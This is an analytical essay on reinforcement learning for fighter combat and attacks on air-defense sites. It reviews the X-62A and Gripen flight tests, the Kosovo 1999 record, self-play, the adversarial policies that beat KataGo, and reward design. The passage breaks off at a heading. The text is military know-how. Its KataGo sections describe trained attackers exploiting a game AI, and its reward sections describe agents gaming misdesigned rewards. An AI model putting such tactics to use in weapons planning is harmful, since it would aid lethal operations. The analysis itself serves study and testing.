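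Aiming within 1° requires very accurate information about the opponent's position. An error of about 50 feet is enough to spoil the aim at 3,000 feet, as is an error of 9 feet at 500 feet. The agents never faced such errors, because the simulator gave them the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that this "perfect state information" was unrealistic. It clearly suited software that could use exact numbers to make 50 corrections a second.

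Accounts differ on whose agent beat the human pilot. DARPA and DeMay and colleagues both credit Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. Heron's agent beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 in the final, then beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed's agent, report that it also beat a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0.

Both accounts can be true because, as Pope and colleagues explain, all four finalists had the chance to fight such a pilot. Only the match fought by the champion, Heron's agent, was the broadcast main event, and that is the famous result. Lockheed's agent came second in the competition. The evidence for its win over a pilot is its own team's paper, though Daniel Javorsek, who ran the competition for DARPA, is a co-author.

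Heron's and Lockheed's agents both used reinforcement learning. Heron's team told Breaking Defense (2020) that it planned to publish details of its learning process. Lockheed's agent switched between three learned policies up to ten times a second. One moved the aircraft toward a safe position behind the opponent, and the other two took shots from any direction, with different levels of risk.

Five wins against one pilot are limited evidence of superiority. An agent that wins only 55% of its fights would still sweep a series of five about one time in 20. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which entered its own agent, notes that Heron's agent relied on head-on shots that pilots rarely use. It also points out that Banger had to fight in virtual reality, where pilots do not normally train. In the last fight, Banger survived the opening passes by maneuvering sharply out of the agent's plane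 of attack, but he lost.

Pope and colleagues encountered a small version of the simulation-to-reality gap while still working in simulation. When they moved their agent to a different type of graphics chip, the same network gave slightly different outputs for the same inputs. The differences were around one millionth, but at 50 decisions a second they built up until some wins became losses. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. If differences this small can change the winner, a difference between real and simulated drag certainly can. Close fights can go either way, though, so the losses did not necessarily mean the agent was worse on the other chip, and it takes many fights to tell whether an agent is worse or was just unlucky.

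### The X-62A flights

The next stage was DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program. It had planned to test agents on small drones first but went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes flights in December 2022 in which agents from four developers flew the X-62A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. A safety pilot was on board. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the program manager, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Unfortunately, DARPA did not say what these differences between simulation and flight were or how large they were.

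The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flight tests that month. The agents tested included some from AFRL's own program, which fought a simulated opponent from beyond visual range. Engineers could swap one team's agent for another's in minutes, and AFRL's team could revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours.

In 2023 the X-62A fought F-16s flown by human pilots, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such tests in the air. Johns Hopkins APL says that the first of these fights took place in September and that its software supplied simulated weapons and enforced the training rules. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within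 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights.

Neither the Air Force nor DARPA announced who won. The flights are good evidence that learned software can fly a fighter close to another aircraft without the safety pilot having to intervene, but they provide no public evidence that it fights better than a person. Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so a finished policy did not simply move from the simulator to the jet.

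The announcements use the terms "AI" and "machine learning" but don't identify which agents were trained with RL. RL-trained agents very likely flew on the X-62A, since APL, one of the four agent developers in 2022, had used RL for its best AlphaDogfight opponents.

In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces his Tunnel simulator, Air Force test pilot Gregory Search describes two design features that made the transfer easier. First, the agents moved the stick, rudder and throttle, and the F-16's existing flight computer turned these inputs into movements of the control surfaces. An F-16 is unstable without that computer, so ordinary software already handled some of the hardest parts of flying it. Second, the opponent sent the agents data about itself, so they didn't have to find it with sensors. The agents received fewer than 100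 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits of data every second.

### From the Gripen to standard F-16s

The clearest public statement that RL has flown a fighter comes from Helsing (2025), a German defense company. It says that Centaur, its agent trained with self-play RL, flew a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea, maneuvering the jet in a long-range fight and signaling to the pilot when to fire. Saab announced that the first three flights began on 28 May 2025 (Joint Forces News, *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E*, 2025).

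The Gripen tests went further than ACE in two ways. Centaur used sensor data to track its target, according to Saab's release, excerpted in ArcticToday's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E*. The team also varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and switched off command-and-control data to test the agent. An agent that had memorized one sequence of moves would probably have struggled.

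Reports disagree about the opponent in Centaur's three Gripen E tests. Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025) says that a second Gripen played the adversary and that a safety pilot stood by in all three flights. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) says that the first two tests were "via a simulator" and only the third was against a Gripen with a human pilot. The first two may have been real flights against a simulated opponent. If so, the public evidence of how Centaur performs against a human pilot comes from one flight.

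In December 2025 the US Navy used Shield AI's Hivemind software to fly two BQM-177A target drones, jets that normally imitate enemy missiles and aircraft for gunnery practice. The drones defended simulated airspace alongside a virtual F/A-18, according to a Navy post reproduced in the Taiwanese news report *（有片）用AI將靶機變「聰明」 美海軍將忠誠僚機帶入實兵演訓* (陳, 2026). Using cheap drones is sensible because the Navy can find software faults before it risks a more expensive aircraft.

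On 18 January 2026, General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, a larger jet drone, used an infrared sensor to follow a real crewed aircraft, predicted its path and took a simulated shot, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Trud, which cited the website Military Watch. The drone also stayed inside its permitted airspace while the target maneuvered aggressively. A tracking filter and a hand-written intercept rule could do all of this, so the test isn't evidence of success for RL unless the developers confirm that they used it.

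DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet came from the ordinary fleet, and engineers had automated its flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. The X-62A is one of a kind, so moving to standard jets lets the Air Force test agents on several aircraft, including in teams fighting beyond visual range. DARPA did not say how the agent learned or how well it flew.

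| Test | RL | Simulated parts | Supervision | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Very likely | Opponents and weapons | Safety pilot on board | 12 flight tests, no scores |
| X-62A, 2023 | Very likely | Weapons | Safety pilots on board | Closest distance, speed and safety record, no scores |
| Gripen E, May and June 2025 | Yes | Shots, perhaps some opponents | Safety pilot | Three flights, no scores |
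| Target drones, December 2025 | Not stated | Lead aircraft, enemies and airspace | Shield AI engineers | A successful defense, no scores |
| MQ-20, January 2026 | Not stated | The shot | Not stated | One simulated kill |
| Fleet F-16, summer 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Pilot in the cockpit | AI control in flight, no scores |

None of these organizations published an agent's success rates in both the simulator and the air, so outsiders can tell that an agent still worked in a real aircraft but not how much performance it lost. Ruitenberg (2026), in *French Air Force plans loyal wingman flight in 2028 in sovereign AI*, reports that France is converting two Mirage 2000s into test aircraft and wants crewed jets to fly with combat drones in 2028.

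### How engineers narrow the gap

Researchers who work with small drones publish more about their methods than air forces do. One common method is *domain randomization*, which changes the simulator's physics from one training run to the next. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to train a drone for aerobatics. The simulator's drag grew with the square of the drone's speed. Training varied the strength of the drag by up to 50% in either direction and the system's delay between 4 and 36 milliseconds.

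Even delays that short affect aim. An aircraft turning at 20° a second swings its nose by 0.64° in 32 milliseconds, more than half of the 1° margin an AlphaDogfight agent had. An agent trained only with a 4-millisecond delay would keep pointing slightly off target in an aircraft with a 36-millisecond delay.

A policy trained with randomized drag has to work whether drag is weak or strong, so it may leave a margin for the worst case and fly less sharply than one trained for the aircraft's actual drag. Randomization also does not cover effects that the simulator leaves out.

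Engineers can instead measure the real aircraft and correct the simulator. AFRL says that data from the X-62A improved both the agents and the models of the aircraft. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes Lockheed on a similar "real-to-sim transfer", in which engineers put lessons from each flight back into the software and tested updates within hours. This is probably the most dependable method for an aircraft that engineers can fly as often as they need. But it corrects the model only for conditions in which the aircraft has flown, and nobody can do it with an enemy's aircraft or radar.

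The learned policy can also choose tactics and leave the flying to a conventional controller. *BVR Sim* (Sun, 2026) describes a simulator in which the policy picks a heading, altitude and speed and decides when to fire. A separate controller for each type of aircraft then carries out the order. Sun trained a policy only on the F-16 and moved it, without retraining, to four other types of aircraft. It won 45.5% of its fights on average.

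This shows that tactics learned in one simulated aircraft can work in another. Judging whether they became less effective requires knowing how often the same policy won in the F-16. A policy that has learned to escape by turning harder than its opponent will also get a less agile aircraft into trouble, even if the separate controller follows every order perfectly.

### When the flying transfers but the sensing may not

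The drone experiments also show that a successful transfer can easily leave the sensors untested. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moved a policy for chasing another drone to a real quadcopter without retraining. The quadcopter flew in an indoor arena of 8 by 8 by 5 meters, where a motion-capture system reported its position 200 times a second. The drone it chased was simulated. The flight therefore tested the policy with real motors and real air, but the policy was always given the positions of both drones.

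*Dream to Fly* (2025) trained a policy to fly a drone from camera images. In the real-world test, the drone flew the course while a computer rendered what its camera would have seen and sent those images to the policy. The drone's path closely matched the simulated one. This is good evidence that the simulator modeled the drone's motion accurately, but the policy still had not been exposed to glare, blur or a dirty lens.

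In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers trained a small fixed-wing drone to intercept another aircraft, but its first flights against a real target went badly. They could not tell whether the policy was flying poorly or the drone was failing to detect its target. So they switched to a virtual target, gave the drone the target's exact position, and flew six runs with the target stationary and eight with it moving.

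The policy could now intercept its target, and it flew much as it had in simulation. Because the test changed only one part of the system, this result ruled out the controller as the cause of the earlier failures and left perception as the likely one.

The flights also exposed a gap in the training. In the simulator, a run ended as soon as the drone reached its target, so the drone was never trained for what came next. In the air, it flew through the virtual target and kept going, and in three of the six stationary runs it then turned aggressively to get the target back in view. An aircraft whose training runs always ended with the hit would be similarly unprepared after attacking a radar, while still inside enemy airspace.

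### What this means for missile sites

According to Search's 2025 paper, the X-62A work lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries and missions beyond air-to-air. Later tests have addressed some of these gaps.

The point about sensors no longer holds for military flight tests in general. The Gripen and the MQ-20 tracked real aircraft with sensors, and DARPA's fleet F-16 has automated sensors. The X-62A itself is due to get a radar under a contract that Raytheon announced in December 2025, according to The Aviationist. But an aircraft against the sky is much easier to find than a parked launcher under a camouflage net, so these tests provide little evidence about the sensing that SEAD needs.

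Few public tests have covered contested environments. Switching off Centaur's command-and-control data was a useful start, but missing data is easier to handle than false data. Search notes that radar warning receivers can report threats that are not there and that infrared sensors can lose a target against the sky. Aircraft may also lose GPS and have to rely on inertial navigation, which he says can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, an aircraft could be about 740 meters from its estimated position after half an hour. This error hardly matters in a dogfight, which depends on the opponent's position relative to the aircraft, but an aircraft flying to a launcher's reported coordinates could arrive hundreds of meters away from it.

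Opponents in these tests still cooperate to some extent, because even a pilot who maneuvers hard against an agent has agreed to the safety rules and has no reason to stay away or hide for hours.

Learned policies have still almost never been flight-tested on missions other than air-to-air combat. The main exception is the missile-evasion agent that Lockheed flew on the X-62A in the Have Remy project. Evading missiles is useful near a SAM site, but it doesn't require finding the launcher. ARTUµ searched for launchers in 2020, but it controlled only a radar. No public flight test appears to have used a learned policy to fly an aircraft against a ground-based air defense, even a simulated one.

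Dogfighting is also unusually well suited to simulation. Its outcome depends heavily on how two aircraft turn and accelerate, and in the American tests both were F-16s, which the Air Force can measure as closely as it wants. A SEAD simulator also has to predict what missile crews will do, and a more accurate aerodynamic model won't help with that.

SEAD is easier in another respect. A policy that decides which road to search next, or when a jammer should start, does not need to make 50 decisions a second or aim within 1°. It could send commands to an ordinary autopilot, as in Sun's simulator, which would avoid much of what made the X-62A flights difficult. The flight tests therefore resolve a part of the SEAD problem that was probably never the biggest obstacle.

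An air force could test more of how well simulated training carries over to real aircraft without a war. Training ranges already have transmitters that imitate enemy radars. Their crews could decide for themselves when to transmit and when to move, and the aircraft could fire simulated missiles. If researchers flew the same policy 50 times on the range and ran it thousands of times in a simulation of that range, comparing the success rates would give a first public estimate of the gap between simulated and real performance for this mission. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's program until July 2026, accepts that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of a real war.

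## Whether a learned policy holds against an opponent who hides and adapts

Missile crews can change their habits between raids. A policy trained in a simulator has practiced only against the simulated crews that its designers wrote or trained, so it may be unprepared for such changes. The best-documented case of crews adapting is NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. Nobody used a learned policy in that war, but the record gives a good idea of what one would have faced.

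### Kosovo, 1999

In *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge*, Lambeth (2002) traces some of NATO's early trouble to overconfidence from the 1991 war against Iraq. The American-led coalition detected nearly 100 Iraqi radar emissions in the first four hours of that war and fired more than 500 anti-radiation missiles in the first day. Iraqi crews soon learned that switching on a radar invited an attack, and by the sixth day emissions had fallen by 95%. By then, a simulator built from the first day's data would no longer have matched the crews' behavior.

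From the start of the 1999 war, Serbian crews used the tactics that the Iraqis had ended up with. They left their garrisons before the first strikes, spread out, and kept their radars off most of the time. An American commander reported that they transmitted for 20 seconds and then shut down. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the main American anti-radiation missile, the HARM, kept flying toward a radar's last known position, but the magazine's *Electronic Warfare Is Dragging* notes that it lost its guidance quickly once the signal stopped. Serbian crews sometimes tracked aircraft optically. Radars in the north also passed their data to batteries in the south, which could then fire with no active radar nearby.

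NATO fired at least 743 HARMs in 78 days, but in the final week it could confirm that it had destroyed only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 batteries. The Serbs launched more than 800 missiles by Lambeth's count, or nearly 700 by an early Pentagon count in *Echoes From Allied Force*, and brought down two aircraft. NATO did well at suppressing the air defenses, because nearly every aircraft came home, but did badly at destroying them. It also had to keep most of its fighters above 15,000 feet and fly suppression missions long after planners had expected to move the suppression aircraft to other work.

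One of the two losses was an F-117 stealth aircraft. F-117s had flown roughly the same routes for four nights in a row because NATO's commander had banned flights over Bosnia. Press accounts of the Air Force's investigation, which Lambeth summarizes, blamed a lucky combination of simple tactics, fast learning and improvisation by the Serbs. The Air Force has not published its own explanation. If these accounts are right, people had made the aircraft predictable, and a policy that always chose the route with the best average score could do the same.

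The Serbian missile crews' aims also differed from what NATO expected. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, said his aircrews had prepared for a wall of missiles before he realized that the Serbs "were going to try to survive". Lambeth suggests that Serbian army leaders would have demanded a more aggressive air defense if NATO had been killing their ground troops in large numbers. How often a crew switches on its radar may therefore depend on a ground war that a SEAD simulator leaves out.

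The attackers also adapted. American operators allegedly put false targets into the Serbian air defense computers, and the defense publisher Mönch attributes the design of the HARM's successor partly to experience in Kosovo.

RUSI argued that in Ukraine, too, neither air force could suppress the other's missiles. Training and equipment may explain as much of that failure as the missile crews' behavior does.

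### Silence and decoys

ALSSA, a US military organization that writes doctrine for several services, warns that a radar may still work, and may even be on, when friendly sensors detect no emissions from it. The sensors may be in the wrong place or unable to pick up that type of signal.

How much silence reveals depends on the crew's habits. In an example with invented numbers, an aircraft fires at a radar with a 40% chance of destroying it, and the radar then stays silent for ten minutes. If only 20% of surviving crews would keep quiet that long, the chance that the missile destroyed the radar is

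$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 77\%$$

If 90% of surviving crews would keep quiet, rather than 20%, the chance that the site is dead is 43%, hardly more than before the silence. A policy trained against impatient crews would still treat the site as probably dead and fly close to it. That would be a bad mistake against patient crews, even though the aircraft's sensors had worked perfectly.

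Decoys cause a similar problem. Suppose an area contains 10 real radars and 40 decoys, and a detector flags 90% of the real radars and 20% of the decoys. It then flags 9 real radars and 8 decoys, so barely half of its detections are real. Only the number of decoys changes between the rows of this table, while the detector's error rates stay the same. The score in the last column adds 10 points for each real radar destroyed and subtracts 6 for each missile used.

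| Decoys beside 10 real radars | Real radars flagged | Decoys flagged | Share that is real | Average points per missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 82% | +2.2 |
| 40 | 9 | 8 | 53% | −0.7 |
| 80 | 9 | 16 | 36% | −2.4 |

An agent trained with 10 decoys would learn to fire at everything the detector flags, which is correct with that number but loses points with 40. The enemy chooses the number of decoys, so a developer can't fix this by measuring the detector's accuracy more carefully.

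A second look helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose there are 40 decoys, and a second sensor has the same error rates as the first but its errors are unrelated. About 8 real radars and 1.6 decoys would remain after both looks, so 84% of the remaining targets would be real. But a decoy that imitates both a radar's signal and its appearance may fool both sensors. The second look also takes time, during which a real radar can leave.

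### What self-play promises

Self-play seems a natural way to train against an adaptive opponent, because both sides keep adapting during training. In theory, it can produce a policy that no opponent can exploit in *two-player zero-sum games*, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

Suppose an aircraft can fly north or south around a mountain, and a missile battery can wait on either side. The aircraft survives 60% of the time if it meets the battery and always survives if it doesn't. An aircraft that picks a side by coin toss survives 80% of the time, wherever the battery waits. No other policy guarantees more. This guaranteed result is the value of the game:

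$$V = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here $\pi$ is the aircraft's policy, $\sigma$ is the battery's, and $u$ is the chance of survival. The *exploitability* of a policy is how far it falls below $V$ against the opponent that is worst for it:

$$e(\pi) = V - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

An aircraft that flies north 90% of the time also survives 80% of its flights if the battery chooses its side at random. Once the crew notices the pattern and always waits in the north, survival falls to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100%, or 64%. This drop of 16 percentage points is the policy's exploitability, and tests against the random battery would not have revealed it.

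Self-play should remove such patterns. If the aircraft favors the north, the simulated crew learns to wait there, and the aircraft then has to vary its route. Idealized forms of self-play provably approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play has an exploitability of zero.

Real training falls short of this ideal because it covers only some of the possible strategies. If neither side tries a third route through a valley, the crew never learns to guard it and the aircraft never learns what might be waiting there. SEAD is also only roughly zero-sum, and the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover games in which the two sides share some interests. When a Serbian crew kept its radar off and a NATO formation passed safely, for example, both sides got part of what they wanted.

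### How a weak player beat KataGo

Go meets the theory's conditions much better than combat does, but researchers have still found serious weaknesses in Go programs trained by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an *adversarial policy*, a strategy for exploiting one particular opponent, against KataGo. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and learned in much the same way as AlphaZero.

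The adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not update as it lost. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

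The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used 10 million steps per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train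 KataGo.

The adversary played Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. KataGo never had to learn about these rings in self-play, probably because its opponent, a strong copy of itself, did not build games around them. People had used the program since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. A Go expert on the team then learned the trick from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

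KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The old adversary soon won none of 50 games against a newer version that used only a little search. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 steps of search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was the KataGo developers' own defense, after another year of training. For the second, they trained KataGo against a new adversary in each of nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network used before. Newly trained attackers beat all three.

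| Defense | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People handled the variations easily, but the trained programs didn't generalize from one to the next. An unrelated attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, also beat the developers' defense.

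After the nine rounds, the program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had practiced against. Another new attacker won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps, but only 4% when the program used 4,096. Over the nine rounds, learning to resist attacks took one-eighteenth as much computing as finding them.

### What carries over to combat

Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Tseng and colleagues think Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust program, because the rules are fixed, an attacker has few legal moves, and the programs are far better than people. They expect open-ended problems to be harder. In combat, a policy's average win rate is no better a guide to its worst case than it was in Go.

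A missile crew, however, lacks the ring adversary's advantages. That adversary trained for the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics chip, against an opponent that never changed and whose network it could query whenever it liked. A crew sees only a handful of raids, usually knows little about why an aircraft turned as it did, and may not survive a failed experiment. Weather and chance also make it hard to repeat a trick exactly.

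Capturing a drone could remove much of this protection, because a drone that makes its own decisions has to carry its policy on board. An enemy that recovered a working copy could train against it in a simulator. In 1999, Yugoslavia announced that it would give Russia pieces of the downed F-117, and several American experts thought the United States should have bombed the wreckage. A copied policy might be more useful to an enemy than a piece of stealth coating, since it would show how every other drone with the same software was likely to behave. Air forces could encrypt or erase the software, or replace it after a loss.

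Hand-written rules also have weaknesses, and an enemy can often guess them without capturing anything, so the KataGo results don't justify preferring a fixed rule to a learned policy. But because of those results, testers should attack a learned policy before an enemy does. A second team could take a frozen copy of the policy, train simulated missile crews solely to beat it, and report its survival rate against the best of them. None of the SEAD studies by Zhang, Garcia, or Chance and their colleagues is known to include such a figure.

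### Varied opponents, memory and new data

Advocates of RL have three main replies. The most direct is to train against many kinds of opponent, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's league. A related method, policy-space response oracles, keeps a growing collection of strategies for each side. In each round, it trains a new strategy to beat a mixture of the opponent's existing ones and adds it to the collection. Old strategies stay in the collection, so later policies still need to be able to counter them.

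Results from games with hidden information are also encouraging. Wang and colleagues point to methods that have beaten professional poker players and to others that work in Stratego, a board game in which players can't see what their opponent's pieces are. Those hidden pieces resemble hidden launchers more than anything in Go does, but the rules of Stratego still list every kind of piece and every legal move.

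Varied training still includes only what engineers think of, and they might leave out crews that track aircraft optically. Pierron and Lahire list robustness in asymmetric scenarios among the open problems of RL for air combat. Engineers can find some of the missing tactics in past conflicts. According to Lambeth, crews in Iraq's no-fly zones first developed the Serbian survival tactics during the 1990s, so an air force that studied those zones could have put the tactics into a simulator before 1999.

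Another approach is to give the policy a memory, as in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, so that it can learn to distinguish between kinds of crew. Silence is better evidence of damage at a site that has already transmitted for several minutes at a time than at one that transmits for 20 seconds. The network can learn this distinction only if its training included both kinds of crew. Memory that resets on each flight also won't help with habits that crews change from night to night.

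The remaining option is to retrain the policy on field data. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that militaries are increasingly considering real-time learning on the battlefield to adapt to new threats. KataGo's developers showed that a program can quickly learn to resist an attack once someone has recorded it. An air force that updated its policies faster than missile crews changed their habits could stay ahead, although it would need to test each update.

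An air force may lose aircraft while collecting the data it needs to detect a change in an opponent's behavior. Suppose missile crews used to wait in ambush on 10% of flights and now do so on 40%. In ten flights, the air force should expect four ambushes instead of one. Under the old habit, four or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so ten flights are roughly enough to notice the change. But if each ambush brings down half the aircraft it catches, the air force will lose about two aircraft over those flights, and their most useful recordings may be lost with them.

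Crews can also mislead a program that learns from their behavior. Serbian gunners tried to lure NATO pilots low enough for smaller weapons to reach them. If a crew knew that its enemy retrained its drones every week, it could leave a route unguarded for a week and return once the drones had learned to prefer it. The same trick can work on people, though a person might wonder why the route had become so easy.

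### Defenders can train too

Air defenders can also use RL. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained an agent to decide which incoming drones to shoot at first. In his simulation, four weapons defend an area with three valuable zones against 50 explosive drones. Each weapon needs time to turn toward a target and to recharge after firing, so the defenders can't stop every drone. The agent picks a target for each weapon based on slightly inaccurate drone positions and sometimes wrong estimates of each drone's explosive power.

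The agent loses points when a drone hits a zone, in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the zone's value, and otherwise its reward is zero. Palmas trained the agent with PPO for 80 million steps, and training went about ten times faster when he stopped the agent from choosing drones that were already out of action.

Over 500 simulated attacks, the agent let through an average of 40.7% of the possible damage, compared with 52.1% for a hand-written rule. Its weapons were locked on a target 67% of the time, compared with 53% under the rule. The rule ranks drones by their explosive power and their distance from the zones, weighted by each zone's size and value. Its published formula leaves out where each weapon is pointing and how long it would take to turn, so a rule that included turning time might close part of the gap.

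The drones in this simulation follow preset paths and never react to the defense. Palmas leaves decoys and coordinated attacks to future work, so his result has the same weakness as a SEAD agent's win rate against scripted missile crews. An attacker could look for blind spots in the defending agent, perhaps by sending cheap drones that the agent mistakes for dangerous ones. Palmas intends the agent to advise human operators, who could overrule it, though they would have only seconds to notice an error.

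## Whether a reward can express what a commander wants

Palmas scored his air-defense agent on one quantity, the damage done by attacks that got through. The commander of an attack on missile sites wants to stop the sites from threatening other aircraft, bring the attackers home, make the attackers' missiles last the week, and avoid hitting ambulances. These aims conflict, but an RL agent has to be trained on a single number that combines them, because training can only compare one total with another.

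### The price of an aircraft

Suppose a designer awards 10 points for destroying a site and takes away 20 for losing an aircraft. An attack succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise loses the aircraft, while staying away scores zero. The expected reward for attacking is

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$$

so a well-trained agent stays away. If the designer cuts the cost of an aircraft to 10, the expected reward becomes 6 − 4 = +2 and the agent attacks, although the aircraft, the site and the odds are the same as before.

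It is easier to judge whether 20 is the right number from the break-even point than from the number itself. If losing an aircraft subtracts $C$ points, attacking and staying away are equally good when the chance of success is $C/(10+C)$.

| Points lost with the aircraft | Chance of success above which the agent attacks |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 90 | 90% |

A commander may have no opinion on points but can probably say whether a two-in-three chance is good enough. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend this test, which they call finding the "indifference points", as one of eight checks on any reward. They applied the checks to the rewards in 19 papers on self-driving cars, and most failed each of the first three checks, which include this one.

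The commander's answer also changes with circumstances. Suppose some bombers are due to fly past the site, which has a 30% chance of shooting one down if it still works. At 20 points per aircraft, leaving the site alone now loses 6 points on average. An attack scores an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (20 + 6), or −4.4, because a failed attack leaves the bombers in danger too. Attacking is now the better choice. The original reward had no term for the bombers, so an agent trained on it would still leave the site alone.

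Designers can set trade-offs between objectives without noticing. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes an agent that commanded ground forces in OpSim, a military simulator. The agent gained a point for each enemy unit destroyed and lost a point for each friendly one, so trading one for one left its score unchanged. It also lost 0.01 points at every step for each kilometer to its goal. At 10 km from the goal, ten steps of delay therefore lowered the score as much as losing a friendly unit.

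Despite the crude reward, the agent lost an average of 0.4 units over 100 runs, compared with about 4 for a rule-based commander, and it inflicted heavier losses on the enemy. Such a reward can be good enough when one plan is better in every respect. The relative values it assigns to aircraft and missile sites start to matter when a plan that saves aircraft also leaves more missile sites working.

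### Hints that backfire

A reward given only at the end of a mission states the aim most directly, but agents learn slowly from it. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) states that relying on the final result alone often makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable. Its reward also includes points for pointing the aircraft's nose at the enemy and a penalty while a missile is approaching.

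Zhang and colleagues urge designers to make sure that a reward accurately captures risk and intent, but hints can easily miss the intent. Suppose a designer penalizes aircraft for leaving the area around a missile site. An aircraft could avoid both the penalty and the missiles by circling just out of range. The designer can correct this with more hints, but each one brings the design closer to a rule-based system, where people write the tactics themselves and RL loses much of its appeal as a way to find new ones. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of RL for language models, adds that every extra hint gives the policy something new to exploit.

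There is a safe way to give hints, which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives the formula:

$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Here $F$ is the hint, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after an action, and $\phi$ is any score the designer gives to states. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and $\phi$ rises by 1 for every 10 km an aircraft gets closer to a missile site. The aircraft earns a point by flying from 60 km to 50 km and loses it by flying back, so a loop that ends where it started earns nothing overall. Hints of this form can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

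Even with that guarantee, an aircraft might keep circling. If the underlying reward makes an attack worth −2, staying away is the best policy, and a safe hint doesn't change that. The designers would first need to know whether the reward or the training was at fault. They could have a person fly a competent attack in the simulator many times and score it with the same reward. If those attacks scored less than circling, the reward favored circling and the agent had learned accordingly. If they scored more, the training had failed to find a better policy.

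Knox and colleagues found hints in at least 13 of their 19 driving papers. One hint penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. They advise designers to reward outcomes instead of methods, and to keep hints separate from the true reward so they can see both totals.

Rewarding outcomes is harder with a team. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents performed best when each earned points only for its own direct achievements in combat. A jammer would learn nothing under this scheme because it destroys nothing itself. The paper also found that accepting some risk of friendly fire could improve combat performance, and cites this in support of its reward. But a commander must decide how much friendly fire to accept, and that decision cannot be derived from a win rate.

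### The Dutch experiments

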